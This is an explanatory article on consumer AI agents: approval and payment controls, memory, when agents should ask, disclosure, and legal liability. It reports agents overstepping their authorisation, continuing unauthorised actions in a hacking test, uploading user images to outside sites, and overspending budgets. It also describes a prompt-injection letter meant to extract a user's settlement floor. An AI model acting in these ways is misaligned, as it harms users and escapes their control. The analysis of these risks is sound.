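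Payments have a firmer approval step. Before a purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, the user sees the merchant, items, total cost and card, then confirms with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. The payment network generates a substitute card number, so neither the dot nor the shop receives the real one. But according to Tom's Guide, a dot can also make approved purchases with cards saved on shops' own websites. The Wallet's identity check may not apply to those purchases.

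OpenAI also plans to let users authorise purchases in advance by spending limit, category or time period, with additional safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex*. This would be convenient for groceries, but a patient who authorised a hospital payment this way could lose her last chance to see the amount before it is paid.

An activity view shows what the dot is working on, what it is watching and what it has finished, and lets the user stop tasks. Users can also watch the dot's browser live and take over, according to Vesti.bg's *OpenAI пуска dots*. These controls help with long tasks, but an email sends too quickly for anyone to stop it. Pausing the dot doesn't necessarily stop everything. Tom's Guide warns that users may have to individually stop scheduled tasks and any work the dot has passed to other OpenAI tools.

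Users have least control over the dot's memory. Disconnecting an app prevents new access but doesn't erase what the dot has already saved. Users can't view or edit individual memories. They can reset the dot, but that also deletes its conversations and scheduled tasks. A woman who resets her dot to make it forget a diagnosis might also lose its reminder about her insurance appeal. Engadget reports that even deleting the dot doesn't remove the chats, files and memories that ChatGPT has saved separately.

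### Rules that depend on obedience

Some of these controls work whatever the model does. A dot can't reveal a card number it never received, or send an email in a mode that has no tool for sending one. A custom rule is weaker because it is written in ordinary language and works only if a model understands and follows it. For example, a dot told to keep medical letters private still has access to them.

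In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. The next day OpenAI launched dots on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. It is somewhat reassuring that the tests caught the problem before the public got the model, but they also show that a newer model isn't automatically more obedient. They provide little evidence of how often the dots now in use overstep their instructions.

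TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* reports that during the July attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents seemed to recognise that their actions were unauthorised but continued anyway. Those agents were taking a hacking test, which is very different from disputing a bill. The article also mentions 53 cases, during research and evaluation, in which OpenAI's agents uploaded images from users to outside hosting sites as unlisted links. These cases are closer to the risk for someone whose inbox contains medical scans.

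Outsiders can also try to make an agent disobey its user. A letter from an opponent could contain hidden instructions for the agent to reveal the lowest settlement the user would accept. OpenAI says its protections against this kind of attack, called prompt injection, reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

Removing an agent's access is therefore safer than telling the agent not to use it. A man with a lawsuit could let his agent read emails from the court but not send any. He would have to send his own replies, but that is a small inconvenience when a single message could settle the case.

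### No separate category for health, law or property

Meta's Muse has a similar payment control, with a security check on each purchase (Engadget, *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*, 2026). Google's Gemini Spark works mainly inside the user's Google account, so the most important actions for the user to approve may be forwarding mail and deleting files.

None of the three companies seems to set stricter rules for medical, legal or property actions as a class. Their permissions depend on the type of action, so an email accepting a $40,000 settlement needs the same permission as any other email.

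OpenAI separates these subjects elsewhere. OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, an index of help pages, lists a health feature, a finance feature and a legal research product called Astra for Law. The usage policies in force from October 2025 until OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November also barred users from automating high-stakes decisions about housing, insurance, legal or medical matters without human review. But that rule applied to users and did not itself make an agent stop.

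Sorting actions by subject would be harder than sorting them by tool. A letter about moving a parent with dementia into a care home concerns her health, her savings and perhaps the sale of her house. A model would sometimes misclassify such a letter, but if it treated uncertain cases as sensitive, its mistakes would usually lead only to an unnecessary question. Users of dots can try to create the category themselves with a custom rule such as "Ask me before you do anything that affects my health, my home or a legal dispute." That rule also depends on the model recognising such matters.

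### When should an agent ask?

A simple rule is that the agent should ask whenever the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the burden of interrupting the user. In symbols, this is p × L > c, where p is the chance of a mistake, L is the loss it would cause and c is the burden of the interruption.

Suppose the chance of a mistake is 2% and an interruption costs the user $2 worth of time and attention. For a $10 grocery item, the expected loss is 0.02 × $10 = $0.20, so the agent should buy it without asking. For a $40,000 settlement, the expected loss is 0.02 × $40,000 = $800, so the agent should ask. With these numbers, the agent should ask when a mistake would lose the user more than $100.

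When the possible loss is very large, the exact chance of a mistake hardly matters. Acting without asking the user would make sense only if the agent made a mistake in fewer than one in 20,000 settlements. OpenAI uses a rougher version of this idea in Codex. According to *Running Codex safely*, the reviewing agent can automatically approve low-risk actions and high-risk actions that the user has sufficiently authorised.

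The rule is least reliable when the stakes look small to the agent. Suppose an agent reads an insurer's letter and concludes that there is nothing left to appeal on a $1,300 charge. It estimates a 0.1% chance that it has misread the letter, for an expected loss of $1.30, so it files the letter away without asking the user. If the true chance is 10%, the expected loss is $130. The agent can't detect this error from its own confidence, because that confidence may be wrong. A company could instead use error rates that outside testers have measured for this kind of task, though nobody has measured them for most of the matters discussed here.

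An agent can also stay below the threshold by acting in small steps. One $50 rental application has an expected loss of $1 at a 2% chance of error, so the agent doesn't need to ask. Forty applications cost $2,000 and have an expected loss of $40. The agent should therefore apply the rule to the whole plan.

Some losses have no price. An agent that tells a brother about his mother's fall before his sister can explain it may damage the siblings' relationship for years. A programmer could assign this a cost of $500 or $500,000, but whether the agent asks for approval would then depend on which number the programmer chose. A more sensible control is a short list of acts that always require approval, such as telling someone about a diagnosis, ending a relationship, declining treatment or giving up a legal claim.

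Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) argues that whether an agent asks first should depend on whether the action can be undone. This test doesn't require estimating p, and most people can apply it to a cancelled operation or an accepted offer. It works less well for messages, because a user can apologise for one but can't make the recipient forget it.

Users may also regret a request that the agent carried out correctly. A man who angrily tells his agent at midnight to reject his former partner's offer may feel differently in the morning. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, covers this situation. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should check with users when it expects that they might not endorse a request on reflection. The same revision moved the principle on controlling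 side effects down to a level where users can explicitly override it, though this may have changed little in practice.

### Approval fatigue

The $2 cost of an interruption is also misleading because each unnecessary question makes the user less likely to read the next one. Kevin Roose of the New York Times tested Operator, an early OpenAI agent, in 2025. He wrote that it asked for so many confirmations that he felt he was supervising "the world's most insecure intern".

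Asking the user helps only if she would notice the mistake, so the rule becomes p × L × d > c, where d is the chance that she would. If she would catch half of all mistakes, a question about the $40,000 settlement is still worth $400. If she approves everything without reading it, d is zero and asking her is worth nothing, however much is at stake.

Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Users ignored 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, a figure Digital Applied uses to argue that constant approval requests are theatre. But the same study suggests that good design can keep people paying attention. Firefox users ignored only about a third of the equivalent warnings, and users of both browsers ignored fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. One possible reason for the difference between the browsers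 is that Firefox could remember a user's decision about a site and so repeated warnings less often.

Newer data come from programming agents. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't mean that users approve without reading. OpenAI's automated reviewer examines every request it gets and still approves around 99%. But people stop reading because someone who approves everything will nearly always be right. There seem to be no published figures on how often users of dots, Muse or Spark approve an action unread.

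Some users stop approving actions individually. OpenAI says that frustration with approvals leads Codex users to switch to full access, which removes the protection. Anthropic found a similar pattern in February 2026, when new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so at least some of them had replaced advance approval with supervision. That is reasonable for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but it would be a bad way to handle a settlement.

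An agent for serious matters should therefore ask rarely, and its important questions should look different from routine ones. It could put ten minor updates into a daily summary and send a separate alert when a court deadline is near. If a request to accept $40,000 has the same button and colour as a request to move a lunch appointment, a tired user may treat them alike.

### Approving a text without understanding it

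Suppose the woman reads her agent's request carefully. The hospital has offered to settle her $4,800 bill for $3,900, and a payment screen like ChatGPT Wallet's correctly shows the hospital's name, the amount and her card. The screen doesn't mention that by paying she may give up her objection to the $1,300 scan. Her fingerprint proves that she agreed to the payment, but not that she knew it might end her objection.

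The same gap can exist in ordinary shopping. In *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI Agent Payments*, Myle points out that a regular digital wallet pays for something the user chose, but an agent first interprets what she wants and picks the product. She could approve the wrong quantity or a variant she never selected.

Longer texts make the problem worse. In a 2018 experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students signed up for an invented social network. Almost three quarters skipped its privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment. The students had little to lose and knew that such terms are usually tedious. A person settling a lawsuit would read the settlement more closely, but may find it harder to understand.

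A plain-language summary helps if it is accurate. The agent that recommended the settlement would normally also write the summary, so the approval request should quote the decisive clause. It should also state what the user loses by agreeing, what happens if she does nothing and whether she can change her mind later.

In a stronger check called *teach-back*, doctors ask patients to explain the plan in their own words. An agent could ask the woman what will happen to her complaint about the scan if she pays. If she wrongly answers that she can still pursue it, the agent shouldn't pay yet. Most people would hate such questions when buying groceries, but they might tolerate them a few times a year for decisions like this one.

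Users can also misunderstand what happened after they approved an action. Hindustan Times notes that approving a payment doesn't necessarily mean the shop has accepted the order. Similarly, an agent might report that it has "dealt with" an appeal after filling in a form that the insurer's website rejected. The user should ask for the insurer's confirmation, since a missed appeal deadline can do far more harm than a missing parcel.

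### Handing over to a professional

OpenAI advises users to review their dots' work, especially for important decisions. Many users can't do this well because they don't understand the law or the diagnosis, which is why they turned to an agent. For them, someone else's approval may be more useful than their own.

The rule for asking can also show when a lawyer's review is worth paying for. With a 2% chance of a mistake, the expected loss on the $40,000 settlement was $800. If a lawyer charges $300 to read the agreement and the agent's reasoning, the review pays for itself if she would prevent at least 37.5% of that loss. A review would be worth much more to the man suing his former partner, because his agent may be badly wrong about his chances. On the disputed $1,300 scan, a 2% chance of a mistake gives an expected loss of $26, so paying a lawyer would make no sense.

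An agent should hand over to a person after some events, regardless of how much money is involved. These include signs of a medical emergency, a threat of violence, a message that hints at suicide, and a document that permanently gives up a claim or a home. In a medical emergency, the agent should tell the user to call an ambulance immediately and leave the paperwork for later.

The agent also needs to hand over a case early enough for a person to help. A lawyer who first sees eviction papers the day before the tenant's answer is due can do little. The agent should give the lawyer the original documents, the deadline and a complete record of what it has told the landlord. A summary alone would save the lawyer time but could repeat any mistake the agent has made.

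Wajo, the small company behind Fo, already has people take over parts of a task. None of the three large products seems to hand users over to a lawyer or doctor. A referral is also useless to someone who can't get an appointment or pay for one. If legal aid has turned a tenant away, an agent could at least find the court's self-help desk and prepare the questions she should ask there.

### Waiting before an irreversible act

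Some legal and medical decisions have a required waiting period. American employers who offer a worker over 40 severance pay in return for giving up age-discrimination claims must generally allow at least 21 days to consider the agreement. The worker can then revoke it for seven days after signing. Many people who borrow against their home in the United States can cancel within three business days.

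An agent could easily apply the same idea by holding an angry email for an hour, or by accepting a settlement only if the user confirms again the next morning. The delay would have some effect even on people who approve without reading, because they would see the second request in a different mood. It would also give them time to ask a relative or a lawyer.

A delay before an agent acts, followed by a second approval, is probably more useful than a right to cancel afterwards. Jeff Sovern surveyed American businesses in a 2014 study and found that customers rarely used their cancellation rights. Cancelling takes effort and means admitting a mistake, whereas someone who changes their mind during the delay can simply withhold the second approval.

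Waiting can also do harm. Federal rules normally require women on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, to wait 30 days between consenting to sterilisation and having the operation. The rules exist because doctors had sterilised poor women without proper consent, but they have also prevented some women from getting an operation they wanted. An agent's delay could similarly make a tenant miss a filing deadline or a seller lose a good buyer.

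The delay should therefore end well before the deadline, and the user should be able to waive it. Counterparties may try to exploit this by setting short deadlines. The hospital's $3,900 offer is good only if the woman pays today. That may be a real accounting rule or a way to keep her from thinking it over. Her agent could ask for two more days, and if the hospital refused but let the original offer stand, she would be no worse off.

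### Telling the other side that an AI is speaking

All these controls protect the user. The billing clerk, the landlord and the brother have no activity view or stop button, so their simplest protection is knowing that they are dealing with an AI agent. They can then ask to speak to the user, treat an odd answer as a possible software error, and decide what to keep to themselves.

Disclosure also protects the user. If the brother knows that an agent wrote "we have run out of options", he can phone his sister to ask whether she meant it. Otherwise, he will assume the words are hers.

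An agent that says it is an AI may get worse results for its user. In a 2019 study, Xueming Luo and colleagues analysed sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as skilled staff, but purchases fell by almost 80% when the chatbot said at the start what it was. A landlord might also hang up on an agent that says it is an AI. Engadget reports that Delta, United Airlines and Amazon ban purchases by AI agents. An agent that hides what it is might manage to buy from them, but its user would be breaking the company's rules, perhaps without knowing it.

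Companies can make it easier for users to disclose that an agent is writing than to hide it. OpenAI says dots will soon have their own email addresses, according to iAfrica. Recipients would recognise an agent's message more easily if it came from such an address instead of the user's account, especially if the address and signature both identified it as an agent's. Users could also openly copy the dot into a conversation instead of letting it answer under their name.

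A good introduction would also state the agent's limits, for example: "I am an AI agent acting for Maria Lopez. I can arrange a viewing and answer questions about the house, but only she can agree to a price." If the agent later wrote that an offer sounds fine, the buyer would know to wait for the seller's own answer.

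## Who is responsible for what an agent says or signs?

Suppose Maria Lopez's AI agent tells a buyer that only she can agree to a price for her house. The next day it writes, "We accept $915,000." She never saw the offer and wanted at least $930,000. If a human broker had sent that message, a court could apply rules that judges have developed over centuries, but those rules assume that the sender is a person.

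### What the law expects of a human representative

A broker's promises bind his client only if he has *authority*. He has actual authority to do whatever the client has told him he may do. He has apparent authority if the client's own behaviour gives the buyer good reason to think she has allowed him to make the promise. Suppose Lopez privately tells her broker to refuse anything under $930,000, but has told the buyer that the broker "handles everything". If the broker accepts $915,000, Lopez may have to honour the deal, although many states also require written authority for a sale of land. If the broker had neither kind of authority, she does not have to sell, and the buyer can claim his losses from the broker.

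The broker also owes Lopez several duties. He must be loyal to her, so he can't take a secret payment from the buyer. He must keep her informed, which includes telling her about a second offer. He must also follow her instructions and do the work with reasonable care. If he fails, she can sue him and the state can take away his licence. Insurance may cover the damages, but coverage has more gaps than many clients assume. For example, Oregon and Idaho are the only US states that require lawyers in private practice to carry malpractice insurance.

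An AI agent's instructions about what it may do resemble authority, but the agent can't owe anyone a duty because the law doesn't treat software as a person. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many US judges follow, said in 2006 that a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense. Lawyers writing for Product Law Perspective point out that ChatGPT has no malpractice insurance and that no bar association can discipline it. The company behind an agent can buy insurance or pay damages itself, so Lopez's harder problem is showing that the company owes her anything.

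### Is the user bound?

In the United States, the main rules come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Section 14 allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and a federal law on electronic signatures has a similar rule that also applies in New York.

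The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to a message without a person's review. In their comments, the commissioners call it a tool and hold the person who uses it responsible for the results. They had in mind systems like a carmaker's computer that orders parts when stock runs low. They also foresaw that AI might learn from experience and act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition.

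Under these rules, the message accepting $915,000 probably counts as Lopez's own. But the Act also makes the effect of a message depend on its context, and the buyer had read that only Lopez could agree to a price. That gives her a good argument that the buyer had no right to rely on the acceptance. An agent that states its limits at the start gives its user some legal protection.

The Act covers property sales because the commissioners found no good reason to exclude them. An agent can therefore commit its user to selling a house if both sides have agreed to deal electronically. Transferring the house usually requires a deed signed before a notary, who must identify the person signing, so an agent couldn't complete the sale alone. But if the acceptance is valid and Lopez refuses to sign the deed, the buyer can sue her.

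The Act's rule on errors protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with *someone else's* electronic agent and has no chance to prevent or correct it. Suppose a landlord means to ask for $1,500 a month but types $150, and a tenant's agent accepts immediately without giving him a chance to correct it. The landlord can cancel if he promptly reports the mistake and hasn't benefited from the deal. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that people can also escape a purchase by their own agent if they had no chance to prevent or correct a mistake, but the rule doesn't go that far. When the user's own agent makes the mistake, the commissioners' comments generally leave the matter to the ordinary law of mistake.

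That law rarely helps someone whose agent has overspent. A US court will usually cancel a contract for one side's mistake only if the other side should have noticed it or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. The mistaken side must also not have taken on the risk of the mistake. In the bargaining experiments, an agent with a $500 limit paid $900 for an iPhone. A seller who gets $900 for a $1,000 phone has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the user probably has to pay. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) describes a viral video in which an assistant set out to buy a loaf of bread for $5 and ended up buying one for $400. That seller would find it hard to claim not to have noticed the mistake.

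The buyer of the phone can't count on his credit card company either. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but a charge is unauthorised only if whoever made it lacked even apparent authority. Someone who gave an agent his card would struggle to show that the agent lacked such authority.

Users with little money may be most at risk of an agent overspending. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, reports that the small model Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 20.2% of negotiations when the budget was low, but never when it was high.

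A user can also be responsible for an agent's false statements. Suppose Lopez's agent makes up a claim that a roofer inspected her roof in May and sends it to the buyer. US contract law generally lets a buyer cancel because of a false statement that influenced his decision, even if the seller believed it. To win damages for fraud, the buyer would normally have to show that Lopez knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. He may be able to show that if she finds the message in her outbox and says nothing to him.

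### Is the provider liable?

The user has accepted the provider's terms of use, which usually limit what he can claim. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was more. For a subscriber paying $20 a month, that comes to $240. The cap wouldn't cover the extra $400 spent on the phone or the $15,000 that Lopez could lose.

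The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may refuse to enforce terms that push all responsibility onto users, under a doctrine against grossly unfair contracts. The terms also don't bind a buyer, landlord or insurer who never accepted them. Nippon Life, for example, is suing OpenAI over filings that an opponent allegedly wrote with ChatGPT.

*Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product, often even if it was careful. US courts are still deciding whether AI software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue such a claim against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The claim could cover the app's design but not the ideas in its replies. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. Even if software counts as a product, product liability mostly covers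 injury and damaged property, not lost money. A patient harmed by a dangerous medicine schedule might have a claim, but the buyer of the phone wouldn't.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles part of this question by treating software as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and covers death, injury, property damage and destroyed data, but not purely financial losses.

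People can sometimes recover money by claiming *negligence*, the failure to take reasonable care. The best-known early ruling on a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused to pay.

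Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

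The Air Canada ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a company that misinformed its own customer about its own prices. It would help a patient whose agent relied on a wrong answer from a hospital's chatbot. It is less useful against OpenAI or Meta, whose agents deal with outsiders at a user's request. Lopez used an agent to deal with her buyer much as Air Canada used a chatbot to deal with Moffatt, so the reasoning may help the buyer against Lopez more than it helps Lopez against the agent's provider.

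US courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, unless the two sides had a special relationship, such as lawyer and client. The buyer of the phone would also have to show what a careful company would have done differently. He has a reasonable argument on that point, since researchers reported the overspending problem in 2025 and payment software can easily block any charge above $500. If the company had promised to enforce his limit, he could also sue it for breaking that promise.

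Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that it caused the harm autonomously. In August 2026 a federal appeals court interpreting a computer-hacking law called Perplexity's shopping agent "a tool, not a person", but expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions in other kinds of cases (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

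### What do regulators require?

Most existing rules control how companies describe their AI rather than how well it does the work. DoNotPay, for example, sold subscriptions to what it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled, and the FTC made its order final in February 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also may not claim without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer. The order binds only DoNotPay, and a competitor that made no such claims could give bad advice without breaking advertising law.

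A New York bill, S7263, would make companies liable if their chatbots gave substantive advice that only a licensed professional may give, in fields such as law and medicine. Companies couldn't avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine, and people who suffered harm could sue. The bill would give companies a strong reason to prevent bad advice, but they might also withhold useful answers from people who can't afford a professional. A state Senate committee approved the bill in early 2026. To become law, it still needs approval from the full Senate, the Assembly and the governor. If the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of 2026, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

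California's narrower rule, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars AI companies from using titles, letters or phrases that suggest a licensed clinician is giving the advice. The boards that license doctors and nurses can enforce it. A chatbot that calls itself "Dr. Anna" would probably break the rule, but one that gives wrong advice under its own brand name would not.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that tell people they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The wording isn't limited to customers, so it should also protect a landlord who gets a call from a tenant's AI agent. The EU has no law specifically about agents that act for consumers. The European Law Institute, an independent body of legal experts, has published model rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers, but these have no legal force.

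In March 2026 guidance on AI agents and consumer law, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent that deals with customers as they are for an employee. The guidance explains existing law, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. It mainly covers agents that businesses use, so it doesn't settle what happens when a consumer's own agent makes a mistake.

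None of these measures would have stopped an agent from paying $900 for the phone. The FTC could act if the company had falsely advertised that its agent always keeps to a budget, but it usually pursues patterns of deception, not one person's $400 loss. The buyer would be better off in the EU or the UK, where consumers can cancel most online purchases from a business within 14 days without giving a reason, though that right doesn't cover buying a house.

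### Should agents owe a duty of loyalty?

Lindsay Owens and Nia Law, of Groundwork Collaborative, want AI agents to follow the same rules on loyalty and conflicts of interest as human representatives. An agent booking a holiday would have to find the cheapest flight that fits the traveller's criteria, not the one that earns the agent's company the biggest commission. Since software can't owe a duty, the law would have to impose that duty on the company.

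Owens and Law rely mainly on the flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which most models favoured the sponsored flight. They also cite Walmart's chief executive, who told investors that shoppers who used the retailer's AI assistant spent about 35% more than others. That figure is weak evidence of manipulation, because people with a lot to buy may be more likely to use an assistant.

One objection to a duty of loyalty is that nobody can say exactly what it requires. The cheapest suitable flight is easy to identify, but honest lawyers could disagree about whether a man suing his former partner should accept $40,000. Owens and Law also expect companies to argue that AI is too complex for such a duty. They reply that a company that can't make its agents act in good faith shouldn't release them.

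This reply works well for commissions, because a company can refuse a payment without understanding how its model works. It works less well for difficult judgements, but the law doesn't require human representatives to find the best possible outcome, only to be honest and take reasonable care. A duty for AI companies could similarly start with a few clear prohibitions, such as on taking undisclosed payments or using a user's secrets against her.

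Conflicts between users are harder to resolve. If Lopez and her buyer both use dots, OpenAI's systems may hold both the lowest price she would accept and the highest he would pay. Many states let a human broker represent both sides if both clients consent, although Owens and Law say a broker can't. A strict ban on representing both sides would prevent any bidder from using a dot once Lopez had used one to sell her house. That would be impractical with only a few large providers.

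The company could instead keep the two users' information separate, as some law firms do when their lawyers act for clients with conflicting interests. This wouldn't remove every conflict, because a company that charges more for its best model profits from giving some users an advantage over others. In Anthropic's office market, the stronger model got better prices than the weaker one. Disclosing which model each side has might help, but it could also push everyone into paying for the more expensive one.

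A duty of loyalty could also lead companies to charge for services that are now free. If Meta's planned fee on purchases through Muse were 2% and a user spent $1,000 a month, Meta would earn $20 a month, the same as from its cheaper subscription. If such fees were banned, Meta might charge people who now use Muse free, and people who can't afford $20 a month often can't afford a lawyer or a broker either.

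But human brokers openly earn commissions while owing their clients a duty of loyalty, so the same duty for AI agents needn't ban all commissions. The law could allow a fee that is the same whichever product the agent chooses. The company would still earn more if the user bought something, but it would have no reason to prefer the worse flight. Disclosing the fee alone would probably achieve less, since labels and warnings barely reduced the chatbot's influence in the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

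So far this is only a proposal. Owens and Law note that regulators can already use laws against unfair practices and undisclosed endorsements, and that these could deal with the worst secret commissions without a new duty.

### Can a business refuse to deal with an agent?

An agent can't act for someone if the other side won't deal with it. CBS News reports that JPMorgan Chase, Amazon and United Airlines don't allow agents to carry out transactions for consumers. Stanford economist Neale Mahoney told CBS that companies block agents because agents make it harder to increase revenue. The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* reports that eBay and Kohl's also restrict agents, while Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify welcome them.

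Amazon's case against Perplexity is the main test of how far the law supports such a refusal. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising its Comet agent as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon sued that November, accusing Perplexity of breaking computer-hacking laws by entering customers' accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily banned the agent from Amazon's site. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the customers' permission wasn't enough if Amazon had forbidden access.

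The ban never took effect. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put it on hold within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and overturned it on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls the August decision the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents can legally access online platforms for their users. The court found that the customers had accessed Amazon, using Perplexity's tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

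The ruling may not protect every agent, because the court relied on the fact that customers reached Amazon through their own computers. Muse and dots run in the cloud, so another court might decide that Meta or OpenAI, rather than the customer, is accessing the site. In September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December a judge dismissed part of the complaint but let the claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

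The appeals court also noted that Amazon can still set rules for its customers through its terms of service. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September with a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions its customers had accepted. If the agent is only the user's tool, the user has broken the contract and could lose the account, even if the agent's provider has done nothing illegal.

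Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also has a commercial motive, since agents don't browse past advertisements the way people do, and The Daily Upside reports that Amazon's advertising revenue is expected to be nearly $84 billion for the year. But its demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable, and a hospital or court could fairly ask for the same.

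The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, sees no easy answer to whether websites should be able to forbid agents in their terms. People may break contracts without knowing it if every website can do this, but businesses lose control over who uses their servers, including attackers, if none can.

Human representatives have more protection against refusal than AI agents do. A woman can sign a power of attorney that lets her daughter handle her bank account, and in many US states a bank that refuses a valid one without good reason can face a court order and legal costs. She can't give that power to an AI agent, because only a person or an organisation can hold it. If her bank blocks AI agents, the daughter may have to phone the bank herself.
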